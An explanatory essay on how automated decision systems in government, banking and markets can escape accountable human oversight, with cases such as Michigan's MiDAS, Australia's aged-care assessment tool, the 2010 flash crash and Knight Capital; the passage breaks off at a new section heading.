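# How automated decision systems can operate without accountable human oversight in institutions

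## What an automated decision system is and what it means to answer for one

An automated decision system is software that makes decisions about people, prices or transactions, or that shapes those decisions so strongly that the human step afterwards rarely changes them. *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026), by the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, lists landlords, employers, courts, insurers, police forces and social media platforms among the users of these systems. Oversight is accountable when identifiable people can understand, change and stop the system, and must answer to others for what it does. An institution can put a person's name on every decision letter without having anyone who meets these conditions.

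The second half of the definition matters because institutions often keep a person somewhere in the process. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, written for federal departments, treats a decision as partly automated whenever software gives an officer a score, a summary or a recommendation, even if the officer then decides. This scope is broad, since an officer may read a summary and discard it. But the guide excludes software that applies a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18, because such software doesn't replace anyone's judgement. The exclusion is awkward for accountability, because a mistyped birth date can produce a wrong refusal whether or not the rule called for judgement, and somebody has to be able to correct it.

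### Rules, scores, learning systems and agents

The simplest systems apply fixed rules written by a person. For example, a council's website might refuse a resident a parking permit because her address is outside the zone. Anyone who has the rule and the address can repeat the reasoning.

A statistical score is calculated from past cases. In credit scoring, for example, the lender uses the records of earlier borrowers to estimate how strongly each recorded fact (missed payments, say, or length of employment) went with default, and gives each new applicant a probability *p* of defaulting. To turn that score into a decision, the lender must also choose a cut-off, based on what it earns from repaid loans and loses on defaults. If a repaid loan earns £800 and a default costs £6,000, lending breaks even where (1 − *p*) × 800 = *p* × 6,000, which gives *p* = 800/6,800, or just under 12 per cent.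 A lender that lost less on each default would accept some applicants with the same scores as those this lender rejects.

Learning systems also draw on past cases, but the training procedure picks out combinations of facts that no employee specified, and the operator retrains the system as new cases arrive. A card issuer's program may block a payment at a petrol station abroad because of a pattern nobody at the company wrote down, then allow the same payment next month after retraining. Scores and learning systems differ in degree. Both come from data, but it is harder to tell which facts a learning system used and how much each one counted.

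AI agents carry out a series of steps towards a goal. *The Agentic Economy* (Gondauri and Batiashvili, 2026) distinguishes automated systems, which take over or assist with particular tasks, from agentic ones, which help choose actions, put them in order, carry them out and check them. The paper does not measure how much firms delegate to agentic systems. A shop's customer-service agent might read a complaint, look up the order, refuse the refund, close the case and mark the account as troublesome. It would then have made several decisions, but the customer would be told only about the refund.

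### Where the person stands

Engineers and regulators describe the human role by how closely a person is involved in each decision. With a human in the loop, a person approves each decision before it takes effect, as when a loan officer signs every refusal. With a human on the loop, the software acts while a person watches and can intervene, as when an analyst monitors blocked card payments and releases those that look genuine. With the human out of the loop, nobody watches individual decisions, as when a bank's software lowers overdraft limits overnight. Someone may still review a decision if a customer complains.

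The labels don't specify what the person can do from that position. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending and left the final decision to officers. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, reports in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that officers frequently followed the tool. It concludes that where staff lean heavily on recommendations, an institution should presume automation and oversee the system as if it acted alone. The presumption is sensible, but frequent agreement does not by itself show that officers deferred to the tool, because they would also agree often with a tool that was usually right. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when available evidence contradicts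 it, could produce the same rate of agreement. Telling the two apart requires examining cases in which the software was wrong.

The statistics are subject to the same uncertainty. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, counts a significant decision about a person as automated only if it has no meaningful human involvement. Its draft impact assessment, the *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), cites a survey in which 1 per cent of UK businesses handling digitised personal data reported using automated decision-making in 2024, rising to 10 per cent among large firms. The ICO adds that many organisations classify their systems as "decision support". In financial services, evidently on a looser definition, 55 per cent of AI applications involved automated decision-making, but only 2 per cent of those uses were fully autonomous. The ICO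 takes the low overall count as a sign that people remain involved in many systems. They may well be, but a survey of the institutions themselves cannot establish whether their involvement ever changes anything.

### Bovens's definition of accountability

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a person, such as a superior, a minister or a journalist, or a body, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. This sense is narrower than the one in everyday political talk, where "accountable" often means little more than well behaved, and an observer can check whether it applies.

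Scholars have disputed whether the last element belongs in the definition, since reporting and debate are arguably enough. Bovens keeps it because he thinks the possibility of a sanction, even one that is never imposed, separates being held to account from providing information without commitment. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because a forum's judgement may be favourable, and because an ombudsman may be very effective in getting a wrong put right, despite having no power to punish in many countries. The forum also does not have to act alone. For example, an audit office may expose waste, and parliament may then put pressure on the minister.

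Under this definition, neither transparency nor prior consultation is accountability, though both are often mistaken for it. Transparency gives a forum material to examine but does not oblige any particular body to examine it, so a bank that publishes a technical description of its scoring model has not yet accounted to anyone. Consultation before a system goes live does not qualify because accounting happens after the fact.

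Bovens's actor is a person or an organisation, and software cannot take the place of either. A program can print reasons, but it cannot be obliged to explain a decision or be punished with a fine or dismissal. When a program produces the decision, a person has to be able to treat it as their own conduct, which makes sense only if they could have changed it.

### Five conditions

From this one can derive what accountable oversight of an automated decision requires. There must be a named person who

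1. has the information on which the result rests;
2. has the competence to judge that information and the software's use of it;
3. has the time to do so while a change can still help;
4. has the authority to change the decision, in practice as well as on paper;
5. answers to a forum for changing it or for leaving it alone.

Nobody can justify a result they cannot examine or do not understand, so a person who has to explain a decision needs information about how it was reached and the competence to understand it. For the decision to be their own conduct, they also need time to consider it and the authority to change it. The forum, meaning the body they answer to, asks the questions and imposes the consequences.

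Other lists are similar. Wagner and colleagues (2025) ask what options and data the human receives, whether there is enough time, and what accountability and liability come with the choice. EDPS adopts four requirements from Sterz and colleagues: a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, the agency to override, and "fitting intentions", meaning a commitment to reduce risks for affected people. Good intentions surely help, but they are hard to inspect from outside, whereas anyone can find out whether a forum exists and when it last asked a question.

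The named person does not have to be involved when each decision is made. A head of lending who can reverse a refusal within days of a complaint, and who must explain refusals to an ombudsman, could meet all five conditions with the human out of the loop. She could also be the right person to answer for the cut-off, since no branch employee chose it. An override changes only one result, so accountable oversight also needs someone who can halt the whole system.

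Naming people also carries a risk. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents and argues that human oversight rules let vendors and agencies shift the blame for an algorithm's harms to low-level operators. The five conditions offer some protection because an operator who lacks authority does not meet them. The search must then continue up the hierarchy for someone who does, though there may be no such person.

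### One refused loan

An invented case shows how each condition can fail even when a person signs the decision. A self-employed plumber asks her bank for £9,000 to replace her van. The bank's software puts her probability of default at 14 per cent, above the cut-off of 12, and recommends refusal. The figure is wrong because a matching error put a default by a previous tenant at her address on her file. Without it, she would score 5 per cent. A loan officer reviews the recommendation and signs the refusal letter.

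Suppose his screen shows only the score and the word "decline". He cannot find the stray default, so his review consists of comparing 14 with 12.

A reviewer who has the whole file can see the default. But if nobody has taught him that address matching produces false links, he will assume the debt belongs to the person whose case he is reviewing. He lacks competence, and EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes training exercises built on known failures to address this problem.

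Training does not help much if the bank gives him ninety files in a seven-and-a-half-hour working day. That leaves five minutes for each, and a call to the credit reference agency takes twenty.

If he does have the twenty minutes, he makes the call, learns of the error and tries to approve the loan. But any approval above the cut-off needs a code from the regional office, which discourages such requests. Advisers in Poland's public employment services faced a similar obstacle between 2014 and 2019. They had formal power to override a program that sorted job seekers into three categories, but EDPS describes excessive workloads, insufficient training and, in some instances, local managers who discouraged or prohibited overrides.

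Even if the officer has the code, he may sign the refusal because nobody will ask him about it. A customer who calls the complaints line hears the same letter read back. No auditor samples refusals, and the bank traces only loans that went bad. If he approves the plumber's loan and she defaults, his name comes up at the monthly meeting, but he faces no consequences for turning away a good customer. He has the information, competence, time and authority to change the result, but his incentives favor leaving it as it is.

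The plumber receives the same letter in each version, so she cannot tell from it which condition failed. A regulator who checked only that a human had signed could not tell either.

### Accuracy, lawfulness and answerability

If the default had really been hers, the 14 per cent estimate might have been correct, but the question of who answered for the refusal would have remained. Whether a decision is accurate, whether it is lawful and whether anyone answers for it are separate questions. The Government of Canada's guide also lists legality and accountability as separate principles of administrative law.

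A bank can predict defaults accurately and still refuse mostly people who would have repaid. A score of 14 per cent is accurate if about fourteen of every hundred applicants who receive it default. If that score is above the bank's cut-off, the bank refuses all hundred, including the eighty-six or so who would have repaid. Somebody at the bank chose that cut-off for commercial reasons and could be asked to defend it. Accuracy also does not make a model lawful, since a model might predict better by using a characteristic that the law forbids lenders to consider.

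Green cites some studies in which algorithms made policy-relevant predictions more accurately and consistently than public servants, and others that found high error rates in tools for criminal justice, education, policing and welfare. But even a model that outperforms the bank's own officers is unaccountable if nobody at the bank can explain or reverse its refusals, or has to defend them. The people it wrongly refuses then have no one to appeal to.

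A serious objection to letting anyone override such a model is that officers who judge worse than the software will, on balance, add mistakes. This is more a reason to be careful about who holds that authority and how often they use it than a reason to abolish it, because a forum can question a bad override just as it can question a bad refusal. Somebody also has to keep checking whether the model outperforms the officers as borrowers and the economy change.

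### Weber and the office before computers

The problem is older than software. In *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920, the German sociologist Max Weber described bureaucracy as administration by general rules, written files and trained officials with fixed areas of responsibility, who handle cases without regard to the person. Weber saw this impersonality as a technical strength because it made decisions calculable and kept favour and grudge out of them. He compared its advantage to that of a machine over work by hand. But a citizen might meet a clerk who agreed that the outcome was absurd and then said the rule required it.

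The usual remedy is discretion, an official's freedom to judge a case on its facts within the rules, but this brings back the danger of favouritism. Green, drawing on the political scientist Michael Lipsky's work on front-line officials, describes a standing conflict between officials' duty to treat everyone by the same rule and their duty to respond to the individual case, with no objective formula for balancing the two.

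Weber also noticed how hard it is to hold experts to account. A minister or a parliament is an amateur compared with trained officials, who protect their advantage by keeping what they know to themselves. Yet his model of bureaucracy included a hierarchy in which higher offices supervised lower ones, and a person could appeal from a lower office to a higher one. Decision software supplies the rules and impersonality of Weber's model, but the institution that installs it has to provide the supervising office and the route of appeal.

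## How decisions in public offices move from officials into software

Weber's clerk handled the file himself. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), by the Dutch public administration scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, describes how that changed in offices that issue very large numbers of formal decisions, using as examples the Dutch agencies that pay student grants and collect traffic fines. The paper distinguishes three stages.

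In a street-level office, an official meets the applicant or reads her letter, decides which facts matter and applies the rule to them. The term "street-level" comes from Lipsky's work on front-line officials. The official handling the case has discretion, so an applicant, a superior or a court knows whom to ask for reasons. But that official may be prejudiced or badly trained, and two officials at neighbouring desks may treat the same facts differently.

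Computers first changed officials' work by making them record cases in on-screen forms. A screen-level official still deals with the applicant, but he types her answers into fixed fields, and the program works out the result or leads him through a decision tree. His remaining discretion is in how he fills in the fields, such as whether he records a bad knee as "some difficulty" or "great difficulty" in walking. A superior can question him about that entry, but if asked about the result, he can say only that he entered the facts correctly.

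In a system-level office, no official handles ordinary cases. A roadside camera photographs a speeding car, software matches the number plate to the vehicle register, and a fine goes out in the post. The remaining staff build the system, manage the process or answer calls from the public. Bovens and Zouridis argued that discretion had passed to the designers, lawyers and programmers who turn the statute into software, because each choice they make settles every later case of the same kind. A minister still answers for the office in parliament. But a driver who calls about her fine never reaches the designers, only help desk staff who did not make the choice and cannot change it. Bovens and Zouridis saw this shift in discretion as a constitutional problem, because people employed to carry out the law end up deciding what it leaves open.

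### From statute to code

A hypothetical benefit shows where the designers have to make choices. A statute grants £300 for winter heating to any pensioner who "lives alone and cannot afford adequate heating", and a council team has to write a program that approves or refuses the payment.

The team first has to define each phrase. A woman whose daughter sleeps at her flat three nights a week may or may not "live alone", and a street-level official would ask about the daughter before deciding. The program has to apply one definition to everybody, so the team settles on "no other adult at the address".

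Software that checks whether a heating grant applicant lives alone needs a data field to test. The team at one council used the council's register because it was the only file available. The register shows who is registered at an address, but not who actually lives there, so a mother whose son moved out in March without telling the council loses the grant. Nobody at the council decided that women in her position should go without heating money.

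When officials' decisions move into software, a phrase like "cannot afford" becomes a fixed test, such as a monthly income below £1,100. Somebody picks that threshold, perhaps because it fits the budget, and it excludes a pensioner with £1,105 a month and a draughty house.

Some income fields will be empty. A clerk would ring the pension office, but the program passes such cases to a clerk only if the team has programmed it to. Otherwise, if the program treats a blank as zero income, the council pays some people who do not qualify. If it treats a blank as a failure to prove low income, the council refuses some who do.

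Finally, the team decides the default outcome, which applies when nobody acts. If a pensioner does not answer a query within fourteen days, the program can pay her, refer her to an official, or refuse her, which costs the office least.

The legislature debated none of these points. The £1,100 threshold would probably appear in published guidance, where a critic could find it and object. The rule for blank fields may decide more cases than the threshold, but it is more likely to appear in a technical specification, as a matter of data handling.

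Software can also stop matching the law after launch. Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework makes job seekers complete set activities in return for income support, and in 2022 a change in the law gave officials discretion over whether to cancel a payment after a failure. According to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*, nobody coded that step. The system kept cancelling payments once it held a record of a failure, without officials considering whether to do so. Staff had wrongly assumed that the people who drafted the change knew how the system worked. *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, a report by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints against federal agencies, records that the employment department had developed the legislation itself. The error went undetected from April 2022 until September 2023, when outside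 lawyers noticed it while advising on something else, and the department took almost ten more months to pause cancellations.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

The unemployment insurance agency in the US state of Michigan introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in 2013, and until 2015 the system issued fraud findings that no official had reviewed. A federal appeals court set out the claimants' account of the process in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). MiDAS compared claimants' reports with employers' reports. When the two differed, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account she had stopped checking when her benefits ended. If she did not reply in time, the system recorded fraud, and the agency could demand repayment with heavy penalties and take the money from wages or tax refunds.

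Fraud in the ordinary legal sense requires intent. The program had no data on intent, so it relied on a mismatch in the records followed by no response from the claimant. An employer's typing error could cause the mismatch, and an unread message could explain the lack of response. A caseworker would have had to conclude that the claimant meant to deceive before she signed such a finding. She could have been wrong, but a court could have asked her for her reasons. When the agency later re-examined its automated findings, it reversed most of them.

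### What Australia's assessment tool decides

Australia's federal government funds care at home for older people through its Support at Home programme. Since November 2025, applicants have had to be assessed with the Integrated Assessment Tool. An assessor, usually visiting the applicant's home, asks about her health, mobility, memory and circumstances and records the answers, using whichever of 11 clinically validated questionnaires the case requires. One algorithm then assigns a funding level or finds her ineligible, and another sets her priority in the queue. A second official, the assessment delegate, signs the decision. In Bovens and Zouridis's terms, the interview is screen-level work and the classification is system-level work.

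Support at Home has eight funding levels, worth A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. A one-level error makes a difference of between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year, according to an April 2026 analysis in Hindustan Times, *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*.

In papers released under freedom of information law, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing describes a calculation with three layers. The first covers what the person can do for herself, and the second covers how well her needs are already being met. The third covers "compounding factors" that make her case more complex than others with similar scores. The Aged Care Rules 2025 set out the first two layers but leave out the third layer's regression equations, which give each factor a weight estimated from data and add up the results. Someone reading the law therefore could not work out which level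 the calculation would produce.

A department official wrote in October 2025 that independent experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". A year later the Ombudsman called the tool a "technological black box", according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Both descriptions are defensible, because anyone who has a regression equation can work through it with a calculator, but applicants and their families did not have it. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026. The Ombudsman welcomed this but could not yet tell whether outside experts could reproduce results from it.

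The evidence behind the formula is also limited. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing says it built the algorithm on more than 22,000 assessments from a three-month pilot in 2023. The consultancy Taylor Fry, whose review is among the department's papers, found that fewer than 3 per cent of participants had completed the incontinence scales or the depression scale, probably because most did not meet the criteria for taking them. A formula built on such data needs a rule for people without a score, who may have symptoms that nobody asked about.

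Taylor Fry assessed the data mainly as a basis for a system that would work alongside human funding decisions in 2024–25. It thought it prudent to run the system for a period without affecting funding, and it treated the question of whether the system could replace the human decision-maker as outside its scope. The *Hindustan Times* analysis adds that experts estimated how much support people with given answers would need, and that no public evidence links the levels to the care people later used or to how they fared. Lynda Henderson, one of the tool's designers, described her "fury" that it had become a prescriptive algorithm. Her case slightly complicates Bovens and Zouridis's picture, because it shows that designers can also lose control of a system, here to the officials who decide how binding its output will be.

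### The removal of the override

Before its aged care assessment tool went live, Australia's Department of Health, Disability and Ageing narrowed assessors' power to override it. Early guidance had promised an override, and Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports that the department removed it. But the department's talking points for calls to assessment organisations, prepared just before the new Aged Care Act took effect, show that assessors could still override the tool to recommend residential care or certain short-term programmes, such as end-of-life care. For continuing support at home, an assessor had to accept the tool's level, even if it showed level 3 and she was sure the person needed level 4. The override function remained in the software, and the department planned to monitor its use and raise improper use with the organisations through contract management,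 though in a "supportive and educational" way.

One of the department's two reasons was legal. The Act requires delegates to classify people by the criteria in the Rules, and the Rules allow only the level the tool generates. This explains why an assessor could not depart from the result in November 2025, but not why the Rules were drafted without an exception for cases that the formula fits badly. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports that Ombudsman Iain Anderson found the department had failed to understand important parts of its own legal framework, and perhaps still did not understand them.

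The other reason was consistency, which is also part of the general case for automating public decisions. Officials are slow, differ from one another, and some are prejudiced. An applicant with a persistent daughter may get more from a sympathetic assessor than a quieter neighbour whose arthritis is worse. A fixed rule gives both the same level if their answers are the same, and correcting a mistake in the rule corrects it for every later case. The argument is stronger when money is limited, as the department says it is, because each override in one person's favour leaves less for the others.

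Sam Rae, the minister for aged care, made this defence in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026). He said that the assessment itself is never automated, since trained people collect the clinical information, and that the software only applies the rules, which "have to be the same for everyone". He also credited this arrangement with shorter waits for an assessment, which he said had once been as long as ten months and now had a median of under a month.

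Rae is right that a person conducts each assessment, but applicants usually complain about the funding level, which that person cannot change. The claim about waiting times is harder to check. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* gives an average wait of 53.5 days in October 2025, with about 113,150 people waiting. That average cannot be compared with a median, because a few very long waits raise an average. Even if automatic classification did shorten the queue, letting assessors override it in a small minority of cases would not lengthen the queue much.

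The consistency argument is stronger, but it applies only to what the form asks. Two women who give identical answers receive identical funding even if one of them has a combination of illnesses that no question captures. Assessors can also still differ in the answers they record. An assessor who expects the software to assign too low a level has a reason to record "great difficulty" where a colleague would record "some", and this discretion is harder to detect than an override with a written reason. The quality of assessors therefore matters more when nobody is allowed to correct the output. Yet the department did not verify that all assessors held the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which summarises *The Guardian*'s account of the Ombudsman's report.

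Allowing overrides would bring back some inconsistency, and sympathetic assessors might use them too freely. The department already had a partial remedy, since the software prompts anyone who overrides a result to give a reason. The department could have reviewed a few months of these reasons to learn which assessors were too generous and which conditions the formula handled badly.

### Complaints, reviews and the escalation route

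The reforms soon drew objections. *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that on 9 February 2026 the independent MP Monique Ryan asked Rae in Parliament whether they were "robo aged care". The phrase alluded to Robodebt, an earlier Australian scheme that calculated welfare debts automatically and wrongly. After mistaken results emerged, the department attributed them to the human assessors, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*, and Ryan replied that the department had "missed the point". Incorrect entries may well have caused some of these results, but assessors who are responsible for their entries still have no say over the result when those entries are correct.

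Liao counts 989 requests for review since November 2025, compared with 170 in all of the financial year 2024–25. Growth in the number of assessments does not explain the rise. The department reports more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, or fewer than one request per thousand assessments. Rae, suggesting that few people are dissatisfied, put requests from September 2025 to March 2026 at half a per cent of 260,000, or one in 200. The periods and kinds of review may not match exactly, but on these numbers requests became several times more frequent.

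A low rate of review requests is also weak evidence that the other results were right. Many applicants are ill, and people often do not know how the tool reached their level. They have 28 days to ask for a review, and the review can take 90 days.

By early June the department had finalised 606 of the 989 requests. It affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132. People withdrew 215 requests, another 102 requests had no legal standing, and the remaining 65 are unaccounted for. The department therefore changed about 59 per cent of the 224 decisions it either affirmed or changed. People who ask for a review are more likely than others to have had a bad result, so this figure cannot be read as the tool's error rate. It may also miss the cases that matter most to the argument about overrides. Rae said the existing review was the right route for problems with the clinical assessment, but that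 some requests were instead about a tool that "doesn't neatly capture" a person's needs. If reviewers are bound by the same Rules as delegates, they can correct a wrong answer on the form but must affirm a poor result that follows from correct answers.

On 3 June 2026 the government announced a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, after the tool had repeatedly failed to register how fast they were deteriorating. This is the only exception it has made for a diagnosis, though people with other fast-moving illnesses have the same difficulty. According to Social Mag's *Aide à domicile*, the Ombudsman's report includes a complaint from the family of a woman with a progressive neurological disease who faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite considerable needs.

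In June the opposition's aged care spokeswoman, Senator Anne Ruston, introduced a bill to restore the override. It would let qualified assessors vary the algorithm's output when their clinical judgement contradicts it, require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and give anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 a right to reassessment. At the start of July, with a Senate vote on the bill close, the government announced an escalation route instead. Rae told ABC Radio National that a delegate who accepts that the answers are right but thinks the funding level does not meet the person's needs could refer the case to the Secretary, who heads the department and would have discretion to depart from the result.

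He expected only "a very small number" of referrals. When his interviewer asked how he could know that before anyone had decided what would trigger a referral, he replied that the department could model the number from past reviews and from how assessors had behaved. But an assessor who knows she cannot change a result has little reason to record her disagreement, so the past may be a poor guide. The delegate, who knows the case, may also only refer it to the Secretary, who may change the result but will know only what the referral contains.

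The Ombudsman published his report on 26 October 2026. He found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably and had not complied with two recommendations of the royal commission on Robodebt, one on explaining automated decisions and publishing their rules, and the other on a body to audit them. In its defence, the department cited its 2023 trials and the 200,000 later assessments. He replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. His findings concern how the department ran the system; he did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. EconoTimes reports that he recommended changing the law to let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department "noted" this recommendation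 and pointed to its narrower escalation route.

A Senate committee sided with the Ombudsman in November. Its interim report makes 19 recommendations, including an immediate change in the law to allow human intervention at the point of assessment, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. A campaign petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, claims that the Senate has already passed an override bill and that the government is blocking it in the lower house. The override had not become law by 29 November, when Yesil (2026) reported the committee's call for it in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*.

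The department has therefore had to explain itself to an ombudsman, a Senate committee and the press. It has published part of the formula and promised an independent review, due in the first half of 2027. Less has changed for individual applicants. Until the government opens its route for exceptional cases, which it expects to do in January 2027, a delegate who thinks a funding level is wrong but can find no error in the answers has to approve it.

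## How trading and pricing programs act on each other without human decisions

In financial markets and online shops, one program's output is often the next program's input, with no person between them, whereas an official must sign the funding level that Australia's aged care tool assigns. For example, when a trading program sells and the price falls, other firms' programs respond to the lower price with their own orders. Each firm can inspect its own program but sees only the prices and orders that other firms' programs produce.

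An invented case shows how such a loop can go wrong even though both programs work as intended. Two shops sell the same out-of-print textbook online. Shop A's program always sets its price 1 per cent below shop B's, so that A comes first in the search results. Shop B does not have the book in stock. Its program sets a price 30 per cent above A's, so that B can buy A's copy and resell it to any customer who prefers B for its better reviews. Each round of repricing multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.30 = 1.287. A book that started at £20 costs about £250 after ten rounds and more than £3,000 after twenty. If B had added only 1 per cent, the factor would have been 0.9999 and the price would hardly have moved. Neither shop can find the fault by checking only its own rule, because the price rises result from how the two rules interact.

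If the shops reprice once a day, somebody has a couple of weeks to notice the rising price, but if they reprice every second, it passes £3,000 in twenty seconds. The manager of shop A may then have too little time to correct the price, even with the information, competence and authority to do so.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by staff of the US futures and securities regulators (the CFTC and SEC), traces the start of the collapse to the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, with prices already volatile and buyers growing scarce, a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held.

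The fund used a program designed to keep its sales at 9 per cent of the contracts traded in the previous minute, with no minimum price or time limit. This rule uses trading volume to estimate how much selling the market can absorb. That is reasonable on most days, but volume measures how often contracts change hands and is a poor guide to how many buyers want to keep them.

Many of the first buyers in the 2010 flash crash were trading firms that hold very little for long. Some were high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) used records of every E-mini trade that identified the accounts on both sides. The version published in 2017 classifies 16 of more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders. These accounts made about a third of all trades by volume on the three days before the crash, yet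 their combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts. The slower firms that also bought and sold all day, which the study calls market makers, never held more than 1,500.

Once the high-frequency traders had bought as much as they were willing to hold, their programs began selling, often to one another. The regulators called this a "hot-potato" effect, because the same contracts passed rapidly back and forth. This raised trading volume, and the fund's program based its sales on volume. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, and the program therefore aims to sell 900 in the next. If high-frequency traders then pass the same contracts around until volume reaches 20,000, the target rises to 1,800, although no new buyer has arrived.

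According to an extract from the regulators' report in Mother Jones (2010), the fund's program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes to 2:45 p.m. Over the same period, all the traders who were reducing their holdings for longer-term reasons sold more than 80,000 net, while longer-term buyers bought only about 50,000. The gap of 30,000 was at least five times the most that high-frequency traders and market makers together ever held. Kirilenko and colleagues find that other short-term traders bought most of these contracts. Some of them bought cheap E-minis and sold the corresponding shares, which spread the selling to the stock market.

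The E-mini fell 5.1 per cent between 2:32:00 and 2:45:28, with nearly all of the drop in the last four and a half minutes. By the end, buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day.

At 2:45:28 the exchange's software stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds, as the exchange had set it to do when a chain of automatic orders threatened to move the price by more than six index points. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and the market then reopened with an auction. Over the next 23 minutes the E-mini rose 6.4 per cent. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause with giving buyers the chance to return. The timing supports this, though one episode cannot show how far the price would have fallen without the pause.

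Many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 level. Many involved small investors who had left a stop-loss order, a standing instruction to sell once a share falls to a certain price. Such an order is meant to limit a loss, but that afternoon it could sell a sound share to whatever buy order remained, for a small fraction of the share's value.

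### Disputes over the cause

The fund's 75,000-contract order was very large relative to the number of buyers prepared to hold the contracts. CME Group objected that it was only 1.3 per cent of the day's E-mini volume, but most of that volume came from traders who would resell within seconds or minutes. The day's volume is therefore a poor guide to how much a market can absorb in a quarter of an hour, and the number of buyers prepared to hold is a better one.

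Researchers also disagree about how the fund's program sold. The data firm Nanex argued that the program never submitted orders that would trade immediately with a waiting buyer. Menkveld and Yueshen, who studied the fund's trades, found that half its orders were market orders, which do trade immediately. If Nanex were right, the program would have waited for buyers, and it would be harder to blame its selling for pushing the price down.

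The role of the fast traders is also disputed. In the 2014 version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last available buy orders before slower sellers could reach them. In the 2017 version, they claimed more narrowly that the relationship between these traders' holdings and prices did not change when prices fell. On the preceding days, the traders' programs had also tended to buy as prices rose and sell as prices fell. Shortly before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, while prices dropped further. The two versions are compatible, since trading that does little harm in a calm market may deepen a fall when few buyers are left.

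The 2017 finding matters for accountability because it means that the high-frequency firms may have had no malfunction to explain. An engineer who tested one of these programs on the morning of 6 May might have found nothing wrong with it. It would be fair to ask the fund's managers why they had set no minimum price, but their answer would not explain why the buyers disappeared.

### Knight Capital's missed server

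Knight Capital's trading losses two years later had a much simpler cause. Knight was a US broker that handled roughly a tenth of trading in listed US shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the SEC's case against the firm, describes how one faulty software installation cost Knight more than $460 million.

In July 2012 Knight updated the program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician copied the new code to seven of eight servers but missed the eighth. Nobody checked his work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. The eighth server still held Power Peg, an old function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on.

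Power Peg originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked. When the market opened on 1 August 2012, orders carrying the reused signal reached the eighth server, which kept sending new orders to the exchanges because it had no working check for whether the customer's order was already full. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades, an average of about 1,500 a second.

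Between about 8:01 and the market opening at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent employees 97 e-mails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and employees generally did not read them when they arrived. After the opening, senior staff saw a very large position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control stopped orders when a position exceeded it. The monitoring screen did not show account limits, so the people watching it had to remember them.

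The technology team then tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They understandably suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it worked, which made those servers run Power Peg too. The mistake shows the limits of human intervention at this speed. Knight's staff had access to the system and an urgent reason to intervene, but no guidance on when to disconnect it from the market.

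Other traders were also affected, as the price of 37 stocks moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half the trading in them. Still, the SEC could trace the loss to failures inside one firm: the missed server, the untested change of 2005 and the lack of a shut-off. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges and to hire an independent consultant, according to NYU Law's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*. In the flash crash, by contrast, much of the damage came from interactions between firms, and correcting one firm's software would not necessarily have prevented it.

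### How a program learns a price

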